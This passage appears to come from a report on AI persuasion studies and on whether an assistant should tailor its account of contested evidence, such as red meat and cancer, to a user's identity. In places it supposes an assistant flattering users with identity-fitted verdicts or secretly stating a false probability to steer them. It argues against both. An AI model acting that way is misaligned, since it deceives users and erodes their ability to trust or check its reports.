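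Researchers have studied diet much less. Karakaş and Jaeger (2025), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, asked 101 people about meat before and after a brief conversation with ChatGPT-4o. Afterwards, participants were less committed to eating meat and believed less strongly that eating it is natural and necessary, but they still found it just as normal and nice. Of these beliefs, the one that meat is necessary comes closest to a claim about health. This was a small before-and-after comparison, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

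A conversation can also change what people plan to do without changing what they believe. Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, built a model to counsel people who were ambivalent about eating more healthily. Participants' intentions to change their diet straight away rose significantly, but their knowledge and perceptions stayed the same. So a meat eater who eats less meat after talking to an assistant hasn't necessarily changed their view of the evidence.

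### Discounting the source

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how much people discount an AI that seems to be against them. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a view that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of the warning added a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then argued for the consensus over three rounds.

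Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning removed 28% of the effect. Among people who had agreed strongly with a misconception, 34.4% gave it up entirely without the warning, compared with 22.1% with it. People who read the warning wrote more and argued more, and afterwards they rated the AI as less persuasive. The warning worked about equally well on strong and weak partisans.

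Ballot and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot was a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. With the same system and instructions, belief fell by 13.8 points relative to the control group among these participants, and by 7.9 points among those who knew it was an AI. The effect was about two-fifths smaller when people knew, apparently because they saw the supposed human as more neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no such difference for conspiracy theories in general. The different subject may explain the conflicting results, or people may have grown warier of AI between the studies.

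A user's low opinion of a chatbot therefore doesn't mean it failed to influence them. The climate doubters in the GPT-3 experiment gave it worse ratings but still moved towards its position. If researchers had asked only whether people found the AI convincing or fair, they would have concluded that disagreement has little effect on beliefs.

### The backfire effect

Hearing a counterargument may even make people surer of their original view. In a 2010 study, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had people read a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Conservatives who also read a correction became more convinced that the weapons had existed. Researchers named this the backfire effect, and it soon became a popular explanation for why arguing is useless.

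Researchers have found the backfire effect very hard to reproduce. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, deliberately including issues that bitterly divide Americans, and concluded that none of the corrections reliably backfired. Guess and Coppock's survey experiments had similar results. Nyhan himself argued in 2021 that false beliefs persist mainly because the effects of corrections fade and people keep hearing the false claims from sources they trust.

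In 2015, Nyhan and Reifler found that correcting the myth that the flu vaccine causes flu made people less likely to believe it, but also made those worried about side effects less willing to have the vaccine. An attempt to repeat the study two years later didn't find this drop in willingness. The original result is still a reason to measure beliefs and intentions separately.

Conversations with AI have shown little sign of backfire. In the 2024 conspiracy study, they reduced belief in every subgroup the researchers examined, with estimated drops of about 7 to 21 points. Averages can hide individuals whose belief grew stronger, and ratings vary from one occasion to the next, so a few people will always seem to have hardened their views. But fear of making vegans more extreme is not a good reason for a developer to withhold unwelcome evidence from them. They are more likely to ignore the evidence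 or switch to another assistant.

### Length, evidence and the strength of the prior view

Some studies find that people dismiss an AI that disagrees with them, and others find that it changes their minds. The length of the exchange explains part of this difference, but probably not most of it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, so the message alone achieved about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. A smaller study could easily miss a difference of 3 or 4 points.

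The evidence offered matters more. The conspiracy dialogues, the election experiments and the British study all point to specific facts as the main source of influence. A reply that only states the opposite conclusion gives the user just the assistant's authority to consider, and a user who thinks the assistant is biased can easily dismiss that.

The strength of the existing view matters too. Lin and colleagues shifted preferences between Harris and Trump by only 2 or 3 points, but a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced a double-figure shift. Most voters had made up their minds about Trump long before, while few had probably thought much about psychedelics policy. An ordinary meat eater probably has no firm opinion of the bowel cancer studies either, and so may be easier to persuade than a vegan activist, whose opinion may be as settled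 as most voters' opinions of Trump.

Paid participants also stay in the conversation. In the British study, people averaged seven exchanges, though they could leave after two and still be paid. Someone at home who asks about bacon and dislikes the answer can close the app after one line. No experiment on forced or paid conversations shows how often that happens.

### Scoring a change of mind without a known answer

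The conspiracy studies count a fall in belief as a success because nearly all the theories were false. DiGiuseppe and Robison count movement towards the economists' consensus. The political experiments measure movement towards whichever side the AI was instructed to support, so they don't need a right answer. None of these measures suits the question of eating moderate amounts of unprocessed red meat, where a well-informed person ought to end up with some doubt.

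Suppose that, on a fair reading of the research, the probability that such amounts cause disease is between 50% and 70%. These conversations would then get the following scores.

| User and conversation | Estimate before and after | Points moved | Distance from the fair range afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vegan who hears both sides | 90% to 65% | 25 | 0 |
| Vegan who hears only the case for meat | 90% to 30% | 60 | 20 |
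| Undecided user who hears only the case for meat | 55% to 43% | 12 | 7 |

The one-sided conversation with the vegan is the most successful by the usual measure of persuasion, but it replaces one unjustified view with another. The undecided user's figures match those in the conspiracy experiments, where people started at about 55 and moved by about 12 points. In those experiments, a move of that size towards disbelief was nearly always an improvement. On red meat, 55% may already be the right level of belief, in which case a persuasive argument in either direction would make the user's view worse.

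The accuracy instruction would also offer less protection. It weakened the case for conspiracy theories because accurate facts mostly count against them. GPT-4o made about 12 substantive checkable claims in each of those conversations, and an assistant could easily find 12 accurate claims for either side of the red meat debate. An assistant that argued honestly might therefore change people's beliefs substantially in either direction.

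Researchers could ask many experts for their own estimates and use the spread as the fair range, but the choice of experts would then largely decide the result. Forecasts avoid this problem. Participants could predict whether a forthcoming trial will find harm, and researchers could score each prediction by its squared error once the trial reports:

error = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the trial finds harm and 0 if it doesn't. If the real chance is 60%, someone who always says 90% will have an average squared error of 0.33 over many such forecasts, compared with 0.24 for someone who says 60%. This scoring method rewards well-judged doubt, and nobody has to know in advance who is right. But there are few large trials of meat, and a trial's result can be wrong.

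Some researchers measure people's openness instead. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a study in which conversations with AI increased intellectual humility and made people more willing to talk to human opponents. These effects are closer to what an answer on contested science should achieve, but a person can become humbler in general while remaining 90% sure of a particular claim about red meat.

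Testing what users know about the research would be easier. Experts dispute whether red meat causes bowel cancer, but researchers can check what the studies reported. They could give a vegan and a meat eater the same answer, then ask both a week later how many of the cohort studies found a link, how large the risk would be and why experts disagree. They could also ask how sure each person is, and see whether people who remember the conflicting studies are less certain than those who remember only the studies that suited them.

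## Whether the account of the evidence should depend on who asks

Assistants can shift their answers toward a user's identity, and the facts they select can change what the user believes. That alone doesn't make tailoring answers wrong. Doctors explain the same diagnosis differently to different patients, and some philosophers hold that the proof a claim needs depends on what a person could lose by believing it. If those philosophers are right, perhaps a vegan and a meat eater should hear different things about red meat.

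### The argument for a constant verdict

The case against such differences has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A verdict reports how far the available evidence supports a claim.
2. How far the evidence supports a claim doesn't depend on who asks.
3. The asker's identity is not itself evidence about the claim.
4. So the verdict should not change with the asker's identity.

The first premise covers only the verdict, so the argument does not apply to advice such as "you might cut down to twice a week." Someone could reject the premise by claiming that an assistant's job is to please its users, not to report anything. But people who ask whether red meat is harmful generally take the reply as information about meat. If they knew the reply was meant to please them, they would have no reason to believe it.

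*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) cites the philosopher Carl Hempel in support of the second premise. Hempel held that a value judgment can neither support nor undermine a factual hypothesis. For example, the share of cohort studies that link red meat to bowel cancer is the same for every reader.

The third premise is necessary because an assistant does learn something when a user says "I'm vegan", and new information can properly change a verdict. Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, calls a factor truth-relevant to a claim if it raises or lowers the probability that the claim is true. A person's diet might pass this test if we knew nothing else, since some people may have given up meat after reading the research. But an assistant that already has the research learns nothing more about meat from the habits of its readers:

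P(red meat is harmful | the studies, the user is vegan) = P(red meat is harmful | the studies)

Unlike a user's identity, evidence that the user supplies can justify changing the verdict, but a sound new trial should change it by the same amount whether a vegan or a meat eater supplies it.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a report should change only when the thing it reports changes. Few people would dispute this. For example, a forecaster should not give farmers a higher chance of rain than picnickers just because the farmers are hoping for rain.

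### When the question itself changes

People who ask whether red meat is harmful usually want to know whether it will harm them, and the risk differs between people. Someone with haemochromatosis, an inherited condition in which the body absorbs too much iron, has more reason than most people to be careful with red meat. An assistant that quoted the average risk to everybody would be consistent, but its answer would sometimes be dangerous. Age, sex and diet also affect the risk, so knowing who a user is can help in estimating it.

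These users are asking about different claims, however. "Eating red meat every day is risky for an adult with haemochromatosis" deserves the same verdict whoever asks about it. The certainty can differ between claims too, because researchers may have studied one group far more than another. In a formula,

verdict = f(claim, evidence)

and the user's circumstances help only to choose the claim.

The objection therefore defeats a cruder rule, that everyone should get the same words, without touching any of the premises.

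### When the evidence permits more than one conclusion

The second premise seems to assume that a body of evidence supports a claim to one definite degree. Philosophers call a strong version of this assumption the uniqueness thesis. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* (Forrester, 2023) defines it as the thesis that every body of evidence rationally permits exactly one attitude toward a given proposition. Permissivists deny this and think two people can sometimes read the same evidence differently without either being irrational.

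The meat dispute looks like a good example. The cancer agency's scientists and the NutriRECS panel, which advised people to keep eating meat, were both well informed but drew different conclusions from largely overlapping research. If both conclusions are rational, an assistant could give vegans the agency's conclusion and meat eaters the panel's, and neither group would hear anything unreasonable. Willard-Kyle (2016), in *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?*, goes further than most permissivists by arguing that people with the same evidence but different interests may rationally reach contradictory beliefs.

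Roger White, a leading defender of uniqueness, objected in 2005 that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Suppose the evidence permits you to believe either that red meat is harmful or that it isn't. You could then take a pill that gives you one of the two beliefs at random, and your belief would be just as rational as if you had spent a month reading the studies. Permissivists reply that people have epistemic standards, their own ways of weighing evidence, and that someone who follows their standards isn't picking a belief at random. *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* (Simpson, 2017) argues that Miriam Schoenfield's version of this reply doesn't solve the problem. On the other side, *Plausible Permissivism* reviews several motives for uniqueness, including the hope of consensus and the worry about arbitrary influences, and argues that each rests on a misunderstanding of permissivism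 or assumes its own conclusion.

The argument for a constant verdict doesn't require settling this debate. Permissivism concerns what different people may believe, and it doesn't entitle one source to switch beliefs depending on its audience. If reasonable readings of the meat studies put the probability of harm anywhere from 50% to 70%, that range is itself a verdict, and it is as accurate for a vegan as for a meat eater. The second premise still holds in a slightly weaker form: the range of conclusions the evidence permits doesn't depend on who asks.

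Now suppose the assistant tells every vegan 70% and every meat eater 50%. Both figures are defensible, but the vegan would have heard 70% regardless of what supported it, so the vegan learns nothing about meat from hearing 70% rather than 50%. The vegan also doesn't learn that some careful people put the figure lower.

A permissivist could answer that the assistant should apply each user's own standards, which is reasonable if the user states them. If someone says "I only trust randomised trials", the assistant can tell them what follows from the trials alone, and it should tell the same to anyone else who asks about the trials alone. But a diet isn't an epistemic standard, and a vegan statistician may distrust cohort studies that a meat eater finds convincing.

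In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) also argues that if permissivism is true, we should worry less when we learn that our beliefs came from the community we grew up in. This might comfort a vegan from a vegan family. It helps much less if the vegan learns that the assistant would have given a meat eater a different verdict, because then the assistant was not the outside check the vegan had consulted it for.

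### When the cost of a mistake differs

A more practical objection concerns the consequences of being wrong. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, points out that no hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had insisted on being, before the first atomic explosion, that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

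Hempel used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Scientists who set a stricter standard for statistical significance raise fewer false alarms but miss more real hazards. Douglas notes that no choice of standard reduces both kinds of mistake at once, so reducing both requires a better test.

A simple rule shows how the costs affect the proof needed. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real harm. Acting as though the harm is real has the lower expected cost if

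probability of harm > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 10% if missing a real harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad as missing a real harm.

This gives identity-consistent answers some philosophical support. A vegan loses almost nothing by wrongly believing that meat is harmful, while someone whose social life revolves around barbecues loses a good deal. Words such as "established", "unproven" and "safe" imply that the evidence has or hasn't reached some threshold, and no single threshold suits both users. An assistant might therefore describe the same harm as "established" to one and "unproven" to the other, and claim to have treated both fairly.

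Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answers Rudner by taking the decision away from the scientist. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A physician wants to know whether to inoculate a child with it, and a veterinarian whether to inoculate a monkey. Declaring the batch safe or unsafe can't suit both, because infecting a child is far worse than infecting a monkey. The scientist can instead give both the same probability that the batch is free of live virus and let each decide.

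Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 60%, and so has still made a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that it isn't a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about a probability. He admitted that his view faced great difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. Rudner has a point, since somebody has to decide when an estimate is good enough to publish. But that judgment is made before any particular user asks, so it gives no reason to tell the vegan 70% and the meat eater 50%.

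Jeffrey mentions a second solution, in which the scientist decides separately for each case whether the hypothesis is acceptable. Someone writing a journal article can't do this for every reader, but an assistant can, because it deals with users one at a time. It could state the probability and then help each person work out what to do.

### The same risk and different decisions

Jeffrey shows how to combine a belief with values by asking whether to skate on a frozen lake. Suppose you think the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the expectation is 4 − 1 = 3, so you should try. With the same belief about the ice, you should stay on the shore if a soaking would be five times as bad as skating is good, because the expectation is then 4 − 5 = −1.

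The same method works for processed meat. Suppose an assistant tells every user that there is a 90% probability that it causes bowel cancer and that, if it does, eating 50 grams a day leads to about seven extra cases per 1,000 people over a lifetime. Each user then gives points to the pleasure of eating it daily, to any moral cost, and to the cost of getting bowel cancer. The value of eating it is

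pleasure − moral cost − (0.9 × 0.007 × cost of bowel cancer)

The 90% and all the points are invented for illustration.

| User | Pleasure | Moral cost | Cost of bowel cancer | Expected cost of illness | Value of eating it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meat eater | 20 | 0 | 1,000 | 6.3 | 13.7 |
| Vegan | 2 | 30 | 2,000 | 12.6 | −40.6 |

The meat eater carries on and the vegan abstains, and both reason correctly from the same account of the risk. Only the proportions within a row affect the decision, so multiplying all of the vegan's points by ten wouldn't change it. The table therefore doesn't show that one person suffers more than the other.

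Neither decision depends on the 90%. The meat eater would keep eating meat even if the harm were certain (20 − 7 = 13), and the vegan would abstain even if meat were known to be harmless (2 − 30 = −28). An assistant could slant the probability for either of them without changing what they eat, but it would still affect what they believe and tell their friends.

The probability matters more to a second meat eater, who gets only 5 points of pleasure from processed meat but otherwise has the same values as the first. At 90%, the value of eating it is 5 − 6.3 = −1.3, so this person should give it up. If the assistant tells meat eaters that the probability is only 60% because they like meat, the value becomes 5 − 4.2 = 0.8, and this person keeps eating processed meat when, by their own values, they should stop. The assistant lowered the stated probability to allow for the pleasure of meat, and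 the user then allowed for the same pleasure again. This double counting most affects people who are close to undecided, and they probably have the most use for an honest answer.

In this example, the assistant can vary its recommendation, the considerations it raises and how long it spends on each. The 90%, the seven in 1,000 and the description of how good the studies are should stay the same. The two meat eaters should decide differently, which shows that a label is a poor guide to someone's values. To personalise its advice, an assistant should ask users what matters to them.

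Keeping the two parts separate is harder in practice because people ask for both at once. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that users ask models both what data show and what to do about it. It warns that a model may then argue for a proposed action when it should say that the evidence of cause and effect is insufficient. Management decisions are among the paper's main concerns, but a question like "Can I keep having bacon for breakfast?" could lead to the same mistake.

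### Values inside the research

Douglas thinks Jeffrey's division of labour is too neat, because scientists make choices with practical consequences long before anyone calculates a probability. In her example, researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and pathologists had to decide whether borderline growths on slides of the rats' livers were cancerous. Other scientists then had to decide whether to assume that dioxin is harmless below some dose. Countries that made this assumption set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. Officials who saw only the final figure couldn't tell how cautious the earlier choices had been.

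Nutrition research involves similar choices, such as how much meat counts as a high intake. An assistant therefore can't promise that a probability it reports is free of values, and Douglas is right that a careful account should include this caveat. But researchers made these choices without knowing who would ask about the results, so everyone's answer includes whatever caution or optimism they built into the number.

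For Douglas, values help to decide how much risk of error to accept, but she agrees with Hempel that they play no part in whether evidence confirms a hypothesis, given a set of background assumptions. "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument. She supports hiding each animal's dose from pathologists so that they don't see what they want to see, although in the dioxin study the liver damage revealed the higher doses. Even her ambitious version of inductive risk doesn't justify an assistant that rates the cancer studies as weaker because its user enjoys steak, since this gives the user's wishes the role she rules out.

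### Whether knowledge depends on the stakes

Some philosophers have extended Rudner's idea about accepting hypotheses to knowledge. Lloyd (2026), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, describes a host who has made two nearly identical sandwiches and remembers that the one on the right is free of nuts. Ordinarily we would say that the host knows this. Then a guest turns out to have a severe peanut allergy. According to pragmatic encroachment, knowledge requires stronger evidence when more is at stake, so the host may no longer know which sandwich is safe, even though their memory is as good as before.

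The main argument for this view links knowledge to action. Kim illustrates it with two people at a station who both hear a stranger say that the train stops at Foxboro. Jeremy hardly cares where it stops, but Matt urgently needs to get there. Jeremy can reasonably take the stranger's word for it, while Matt ought to check. If knowing something entitles you to act on it, and Matt isn't entitled to act, then Matt doesn't know that the train stops there, even though Jeremy does and they have the same evidence.

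If the same holds for what an assistant may tell its users, "Scientists know that bacon causes cancer" might be fine for one user and false for another. Critics reject the link between knowledge and action. Kim reports the counterexample of a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove but sensibly checks the chart again before operating. Some versions of the view also have the strange consequence that a person can come to know something merely because further evidence has become more expensive to get. Lloyd gives the evidentialist's simpler diagnosis that the guest's allergy changes what the host should do but not what the host knows.

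An assistant can respect either view by telling both users how strong the evidence is and avoiding the word "know". This works because, as Kim explains, most versions of pragmatic encroachment leave the strength of the evidence alone and change only how much of it knowledge requires. A more radical version holds that the stakes change the strength of the evidence itself, which would contradict the second premise. Kim notes that it would then be an open question whether anything is purely a matter of evidence. The intuition about the sandwich does not seem a good enough reason to accept that.

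Pragmatic encroachment also supports flattering answers less than it first appears to. A meat eater may become ill if an assistant wrongly reassures them, and loses a pleasure if it wrongly alarms them, while a vegan who will never eat meat has little to lose either way. The view would therefore require more evidence before the assistant told the meat eater anything definite, including that meat is harmless, which is what an assistant giving identity-consistent answers would most readily tell them.

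### Messages fitted to the listener

Giving every user the same verdict may be more accurate, but it does no good if the user won't believe it. Suppose a meat eater thinks it 10% likely that red meat is harmful, and a fair reading of the research supports 60%. If the assistant says 60%, the user decides that it is biased and stays at 10%. If it falsely says 40%, the user finds that more reasonable and moves to 30%, which is closer to what the research supports.

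Experiments on persuasion suggest that most people don't behave this way, which makes the objection less serious. On average, even people with strong convictions moved a little toward unwelcome evidence, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no advantage in fitting arguments to the listener's values. These studies mostly concerned politics and conspiracies, so some committed meat eaters may well be harder to persuade.

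The assistant can also change how it presents the evidence without changing its conclusion. It can tell a meat eater that the extra risk for any one person is small and that a respected panel saw no need to cut down, and still say 60%. A vegan should hear both facts too, perhaps later in the answer. This works only if the caveats don't obscure the number.

Giving the false 40% is a kind of epistemic paternalism. *Epistemic Paternalism, and Epistemic Permissivism* describes this partly as acting on someone's inquiry without consulting them, for their own epistemic good. It argues that most writers on the subject define that good too narrowly as true belief, and that rational or justified belief also matters. The meat eater who moves to 30% has a somewhat more accurate belief, but it rests on a made-up number that they will keep using when they read the next study or compare the risk of meat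 with the risk of alcohol.

The policy also works only while it stays secret. If meat eaters learned that the assistant subtracts 20 points for them, they could add the points back or stop listening. The assistant would also have to be quite sure of its own 60% to justify using deception to steer anyone toward it, and experts who have spent their careers on the subject disagree about that figure.

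### Common facts and common errors

Another reason to keep the verdict constant is that people who make decisions together need some agreement about the facts. Suppose parents are debating whether their school should serve bacon, and an assistant has told the vegan parents that the evidence against it is strong and the others that it is weak. Each side thinks the other is misinformed and shows the assistant's answer as proof. If they had all received the same account, they might have found that they agreed about the risk and disagreed only about whether children should be free to choose, which is the question they have to settle.

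Public debate doesn't require a completely common account of the facts, since people argued about politics for centuries with newspapers that gave them different ones. But a newspaper prints the same edition for all its readers, so its opponents can buy a copy and criticise it, whereas nobody else sees what an assistant tells a user in private. Both groups of parents also believe they consulted the same source, so the only obvious explanation for the conflict is that the other side is lying or misread the answer.

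One objection to the collective argument is that if an assistant gives everyone the same wrong answer, it misleads everyone at once, and nobody is left to notice the mistake. Giving different users different answers at least keeps both views in circulation. This worry is more than theoretical in nutrition, where official advice has changed within living memory.

A small model helps to weigh the objection. Suppose 1,000 people, half of them vegans and half meat eaters, ask a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Any assistant that tries to answer it has a 20% chance of being wrong. The table compares three arrangements. In the last one, five assistants serve 200 people each and make their mistakes independently.

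| Arrangement | Average number misled | Chance that everyone is misled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One assistant, same answer for all | 200 | 20% |
| One assistant, answers that match the user's diet | 500 | 0% |
| Five independent assistants, each with the same answer for all its users | 200 | 0.03% |

Matching answers to diets prevents everyone from being wrong at once, but only by guaranteeing that half the people are always wrong. The five independent assistants provide nearly the same protection without lowering average accuracy. They also let people check answers by comparing assistants, and someone who asks three and goes with the majority will be wrong only about 10% of the time.

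The objection is therefore a good argument for having several independent sources. Real assistants fall well short of the model because developers train them on much of the same text, so their mistakes probably overlap. A uniform answer from one dominant assistant would be dangerous, and people would still need scientists who go back to the data and disagree. In the dioxin case, Douglas reports that liver tumours were significantly more common at the two higher doses than in untreated rats on each of three separate evaluations of the same rat livers, so that finding doesn't depend on one group's judgment.

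Identity-consistent answers would make this kind of checking less useful. A vegan who doubts the first assistant may ask a second and a third, revealing the same diet each time, directly or indirectly. If all three adapt their answers to that cue, they will agree, and the vegan will mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

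## What even-handedness requires when the evidence is uncertain

An assistant can give every user the same answer and still answer badly. It might tell them all that a nearly settled question is unresolved, or refuse to tell any of them where the evidence points.

People who ask for even-handed answers may want an assistant to give each side equal space, describe the dispute without a verdict, weight each view by how widely experts accept it, or weight each view by the evidence for it. These four standards lead to much the same answer on many questions, but they lead to different answers on red meat.

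### Equal space and silence

Giving each side equal space suits questions of value and taste. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, uses the example of a user asking whether to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder. The approved answer spends a paragraph on each option, while the rejected one lectures the user about shelters. Research can't settle how much someone should care about a predictable temperament in a dog, so an assistant has little reason to favor either side. Equal space is also easy to check, and it limits the harm from an assistant's bias because even a biased assistant has to present the other side.

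Giving each side equal space fails when the evidence is lopsided. An answer that spent half its length on the claim that vaccines cause autism would mislead readers. The result also depends on how the writer counts the sides. Suppose some experts think red meat is harmless, some think it is slightly harmful and others think it is very harmful. If each view gets equal space, two-thirds of the answer describes harm. If the writer merges the last two views, that share falls to half, although the evidence hasn't changed.

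An assistant that is silent on the verdict sets out the arguments or studies and lets the user draw the conclusion. This works best for moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, where OpenAI generally wants its models to describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. There is a good reason for such restraint. As Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, point out, a model that talks with a huge number of people could affect society far more by nudging them towards its views than any one person could. (The constitution is the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and behavior it wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training.)

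Silence is a poor response to empirical questions. Someone who asks whether bacon causes cancer wants to know what the studies show overall, and few people can work that out from a list of cohort studies. Neither company accepts silence as a general policy. Askell and colleagues call deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice" and count them as a breach of honesty. OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as an agenda itself, because it favors the status quo.

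Saying that nobody knows is a judgment about the evidence, which makes it different from staying silent. The evidence supports that judgment on the long-term effects of a carnivore diet on athletes, for example.

### Expert acceptance and evidence

Specialists often know things that the published results don't show, such as which research groups are careful and which findings look too good to be true. Weighting views by expert acceptance makes use of that knowledge. In 2021, Bryant and colleagues pooled trials of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, as a treatment for COVID-19 and estimated with moderate certainty that it cut deaths by 62%. The World Health Organization (WHO) had advised doctors to use the drug only in clinical trials. Soon afterwards, the website hosting one of the most favorable studies withdrew it over concerns about its data, and large later trials found no meaningful benefit.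 An assistant that followed the WHO would have avoided recommending ivermectin on the basis of the pooled results.

Advice about peanuts went wrong in the opposite way. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended that children at high risk of allergies eat no peanuts until the age of three, although no good trial supported this. Du Toit and colleagues (2015) reported a trial of 640 high-risk infants, who either ate peanut products regularly or avoided them. By the age of five, 17.2% of the children who avoided peanuts were allergic to them, compared with 3.2% of those who ate them. In 2005, an assistant that weighted views by how widely they were accepted would have passed on the academy's advice with confidence, while one that weighted them by evidence would have added that nobody had properly tested it.

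Agreement among experts is itself evidence, but its strength depends on how they came to agree. Suppose ten experts each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and nine say yes. If they judged independently and neither answer was likelier to begin with, the odds in favor of yes are

(0.7 / 0.3)^(9 − 1) ≈ 880 to 1

If the nine all took their view from the same review article, they count as one expert. The dissenter then cancels them out, and the odds are even. Real experts fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and an assistant can't tell where if it only counts how many experts hold each view.

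Weighting by evidence is difficult too, because somebody has to choose a method. In the red meat dispute, the cancer agency's scientists counted laboratory findings, but the panel that advised people to keep eating meat did not. An assistant that picks one of these methods, or invents its own, adds another fallible opinion to the dispute. Language models also learn about the evidence largely from what people have written about it, so an assistant that seems to weigh the studies may partly be repeating the majority view.

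An AI should probably base its verdict on the evidence and report expert opinion alongside it as a check. If the two differ, it should tell the user. Blending them would hide the most useful fact about the peanut advice, that many doctors accepted it on weak grounds.

The two standards nearly agree on processed meat. On unprocessed red meat, the official advice is firmer than the studies behind it, since many guidelines recommend limits while reviewers who use the GRADE system rate the evidence as low-certainty. An answer that says only "experts say red meat is harmful" or only "the evidence is weak" is therefore incomplete.

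### What false balance does to readers

Most research on false balance concerns journalism. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. A little over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that natural changes explain it. By following a professional norm of fairness, the reporters misrepresented the science.

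Dixon and Clarke (2013) gave more than 300 people different news articles about vaccines and autism. Those who read claims both for and against a link became less certain that vaccines don't cause autism. They were also more likely to think that experts were divided, which seemed to explain much of their uncertainty.

An experiment by Derek Koehler (2016) is more worrying for assistant designers because the participants had the correct information. They all saw how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement overall, and they distinguished less clearly in their ratings between issues on which the panel nearly agreed and issues on which it was split. An assistant could have the same effect if it accurately reports that most experts hold one view and then writes a paragraph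 for each side.

The journalism researcher Sharon Dunwoody (2005) proposed weight-of-evidence reporting as a remedy. Reporters can still quote both sides, but they also tell readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. Kohl and colleagues (2016) found that describing how expert opinion is divided between competing claims could reduce the needless uncertainty that balanced coverage creates. Imundo and Rapp (2022) reported similar benefits for articles on climate change. Koehler's readers had only a count, which may be easier to ignore than a sentence explaining what it means.

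These experiments mostly used questions with a clear answer, so any drop in uncertainty was an improvement. On unprocessed red meat, readers ought to remain somewhat unsure. A sentence about the weight of evidence could do harm there if it made evidence that slightly favors one side sound conclusive, and the experiments give little guidance on how to word it.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

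Developers might worry that users will stop trusting an assistant that keeps admitting doubt. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They presented facts such as unemployment figures with and without uncertainty. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly. Saying in words that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more.

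The kind of uncertainty matters too. In a 2020 review of experiments on science communication, Gustafson and Rice found that error ranges and similar technical uncertainty usually had neutral or positive effects, whereas disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. An honest answer about red meat has to mention expert disagreement, so it risks those negative effects. Explaining why the experts disagree may help, since readers might otherwise assume that one side is incompetent or corrupt.

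Leaving out the quality of the evidence isn't neutral either. Schneider and colleagues (2022) told people about the effectiveness of eye protection against COVID-19 and varied what they said about the quality of the evidence. People who were told the quality was low trusted the information less and thought the measure less effective. Those who were told nothing about quality responded much like those who were told it was high. A user who gets the 18% figure for processed meat without comment may therefore assume that it rests on high-quality evidence.

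Some loss of trust is also deserved. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions using a simulated AI search engine. When its answers included first-person doubt, as in "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

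Admitting uncertainty early may protect trust when conflicting information appears later. Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed people in the UK either a confident or an uncertain announcement about a new COVID-19 vaccine, then gave them information that conflicted with it. Trust fell more among those who had read the confident version. This matters for nutrition too, because the advice changes often.

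In its specification, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty whenever doing so should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake would have serious consequences. By default, the models should use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" and avoid percentages unless the user asks for them, although they may give ranges for uncertain quantities. The first-person phrases fit Kim and colleagues' results. The preference for words over numbers fits van der Bles and colleagues' results less well, although the numbers in their work were ranges around statistics, not a model's confidence in its own answer. A range is probably better than "might be somewhat higher" for describing the size of the bowel cancer risk.

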